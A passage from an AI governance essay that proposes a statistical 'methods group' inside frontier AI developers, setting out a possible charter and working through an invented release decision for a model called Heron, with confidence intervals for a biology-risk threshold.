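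Auditors' work would also overlap with the methods group's. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) wants auditors to check whether a developer has left out important evaluations, and to try predicting later results from earlier ones. This would show decision-makers how far to trust the tests. Schuett suggests that the head of internal audit might tell the board that the company's method for evaluating risks is flawed. A methods group can't give the board that kind of assurance about methods it designed, so the auditors should examine its work too.

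Auditors cannot replace the methods group either, because they usually arrive too late. A company that releases a major model every 110 days and audits its evaluations once a year would release about three models between audits. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, but even these would take up nearly half the time between releases.

When Schuett revised the article on internal audit in 2024, no frontier AI developer seemed to have such a function, although big technology companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't mention an internal audit function. A developer without internal auditors could begin by hiring an outside firm. The online bank Monzo did this in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024, according to Gomez and colleagues.

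The EU Code of Practice (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) does not mention methods groups, but it separates these roles in a similar way. A developer can satisfy this part of the Code by having an executive who does not run research or product development monitor risk management, and by having someone such as a head of internal audit report to the board or another independent body. Under this arrangement, OpenAI would need an executive other than Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety, to do the monitoring.

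### A possible charter

A charter would set out what the group's members may refuse to do and when everyone else should involve them. The table marks which rules have a precedent in drug companies and which are conjecture.

| Item | Possible rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The head answers to an executive who does not run research or products | Conjecture; drug companies' groups usually belong to the statistics department |
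| Protected time | Outside their four-month placements, members keep four days a week free for methods | Precedent for protected time; the amount is conjecture |
| Consultation | Teams must ask for advice before they settle the plan for a test that could affect a release, but need not follow it | Precedent for advice; American methodologists have only discussed making it compulsory |
| Shared software | The group maintains the programs that calculate scores and margins of error | Precedent |
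| Training | The group runs courses, holds open consulting hours and keeps a library of worked examples | Precedent |
| Publication | The group publishes its methods unless they reveal test questions, security weaknesses or trade secrets | Precedent, though an AI developer would need more exceptions |
| Access to senior leaders | The head attends release reviews without a vote, and meets the board's safety committee twice a year | Precedent for joining advisory boards; the board meetings are conjecture |
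| Rejected advice | Anyone who rejects the group's formal advice writes down why, and the board committee gets a copy | Conjecture |

Under these rules, each member would have about six and a half months a year for methods work. The group would also need a guaranteed share of the company's computing power. AGILE's statisticians could test their trial design on one computer, but people who study AI evaluations have to run large models, which takes computing power that product teams also want. The EU Code includes computing power among the resources a company should give staff who manage serious risks.

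If the group reports to an executive who doesn't run research or products, that executive may well also be in charge of the risk managers. Model teams could then suspect that anything they tell a methodologist will reach the risk managers. The group's charter could make consultations confidential unless a team goes on to use a flawed result in a decision.

The record of rejected advice is the most speculative item. Devenport and colleagues describe nothing like it in drug companies, perhaps because a regulator will examine a poor analysis anyway. Under the EU Code, companies should keep track of key decisions about risk. OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that could undermine that reasoning. But a company could do both without recording the advice it rejected.

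Such a record could also do harm. Lawyers may worry that it will be used in court, and managers may stop asking questions if the answers go on file. To limit these problems, the company could record only formal advice about a possible release, with each piece of advice kept to one page and signed by the head of the group.

### An invented release

Suppose a developer expects to finish training a model called Heron on 1 April and has promised customers that it will launch on 15 May.

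In February, the biology team, the methods group and the people who will review the release agree that they need to know whether Heron could help novices solve problems in dangerous laboratory work. They choose 300 tasks, three about each of 100 experiments. If Heron can solve at least 60% of such tasks, the company will add a strict filter to Heron's answers about biology. They also agree that the company may treat Heron as below this threshold only if the entire 95% confidence interval for its success rate is below 60%.

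In April, the testers log two departures from the plan. The training team gives them a newer version of Heron halfway through, so they start again. They then drop 24 tasks after someone finds the answers on a public website. Heron solves 132 of the remaining 276, or 48%. Its results on tasks about the same experiment tend to be similar, so the margin of error is about 8 points instead of 6, and the interval is 40% to 56%. With the leaked tasks included, the score would be 51% and the top of the interval would be 59%, so dropping them does not change the conclusion.

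On 9 May, a biologist gives Heron a tool for searching laboratory protocols. Heron now solves 155 of the 276 tasks, or 56%, with an interval from 48% to 64%.

The product manager points out that 56% is less than 60% and that the search tool was not in the plan. The methods group replies that the February rule applies to the whole interval. It adds that the company wrote the plan to stop people from discarding results they disliked, so the company shouldn't use it to discard this one. The manager has a point about the search tool, since testers who keep adding tools until they find something alarming could delay any model. But Heron's users will have search tools too, so the second score is more realistic.

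More testing can't settle the question before the launch. If the score stayed at 56%, the testers would need nearly 1,200 tasks to bring the top of the interval down to 60%. The biologists can write about 50 a week, so the extra 900 would take them four months.

The methods group sends a one-page report to the release reviewers, none of whom manages the group. In it, the group gives both results and both departures, explains that the company can't rule out a score of 60%, and recommends the strict filter, but takes no position on the launch date. The reviewers recommend launching on time with the strict filter, even though it will block more harmless questions from biology students. Engineers had built the filter before anyone knew whether Heron would need it; otherwise, the reviewers would have had to choose between a delay and a weaker safeguard.

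The chief executive rejects the advice and decides to launch with the ordinary filter. Under the charter, they have to write down the reason and what would change the decision. The biologists will write 300 more tasks, and if the interval for all the tasks still reaches 60% after six weeks, the company will turn on the strict filter. The board's safety committee receives the record before the launch and allows the launch to go ahead.

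Heron solves 58% of the new tasks. Across all 576 tasks it scores 57%, with an interval from 51% to 63%. The question is still open, but the chief executive's condition requires the strict filter, so the company adds it. Anyone who wanted to misuse Heron has had six weeks to try with only the weaker filter in place. If the company had let people download the model, it could not have corrected the decision, because, as Schuett notes, a developer can't take back a model once it is freely available.

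The methods group did not get what it wanted in May. But without the record, the chief executive could have promised only to "keep monitoring" the risk, leaving the board nothing specific to check in June.

### How the group could fail

The developer may not find enough good people. Schuett thinks few candidates know both AI and internal audit, and suggests hiring from each field and training people in the other. A methods group could likewise hire statisticians and AI researchers and train each in the other's field, but if it took its 12 members from the company's evaluation teams, fewer people would be left to run the tests. Early signs of a shortage would include longer waits for a consultation, the loss of protected time before each launch, and software that only one person can repair. The head could check for the last of these by asking somebody else to fix the software while the expert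 is on holiday.

The group could also slow the company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. A methodologist who catches a flaw while helping to plan a test should cause less delay than an auditor who finds it three months later. The company could check this by recording how many days each consultation adds and whether the advice changed the test, the result or the safeguards. If 20 consultations add 60 days and change nothing, the group is probably asking for too much. The company should also count how many results reviewers used even though the group hadn't seen the test plan. A rising number would suggest that teams are avoiding consultation.

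A more serious danger is that the group makes weak decisions look respectable. Schuett notes that critics of financial auditing worry that companies care more about being seen to have an audit than about what it finds. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written policies before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed known weaknesses. An AI developer could similarly announce that its methodologists had reviewed the evidence for a release without mentioning that they had disagreed. An auditor could catch this by comparing the group's original advice with the summary that reviewers received and with the published system card.

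The number of rejections is harder to interpret. Managers who reject most of the group's advice are probably ignoring it. But if they never reject any, the advice may be excellent, or members may have learned to recommend only what managers already want. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and they could do the same to methodologists. The EU Code suggests anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. If members of the methods group report in such a survey that they have softened their advice, the board should not be reassured by a lack of rejections.
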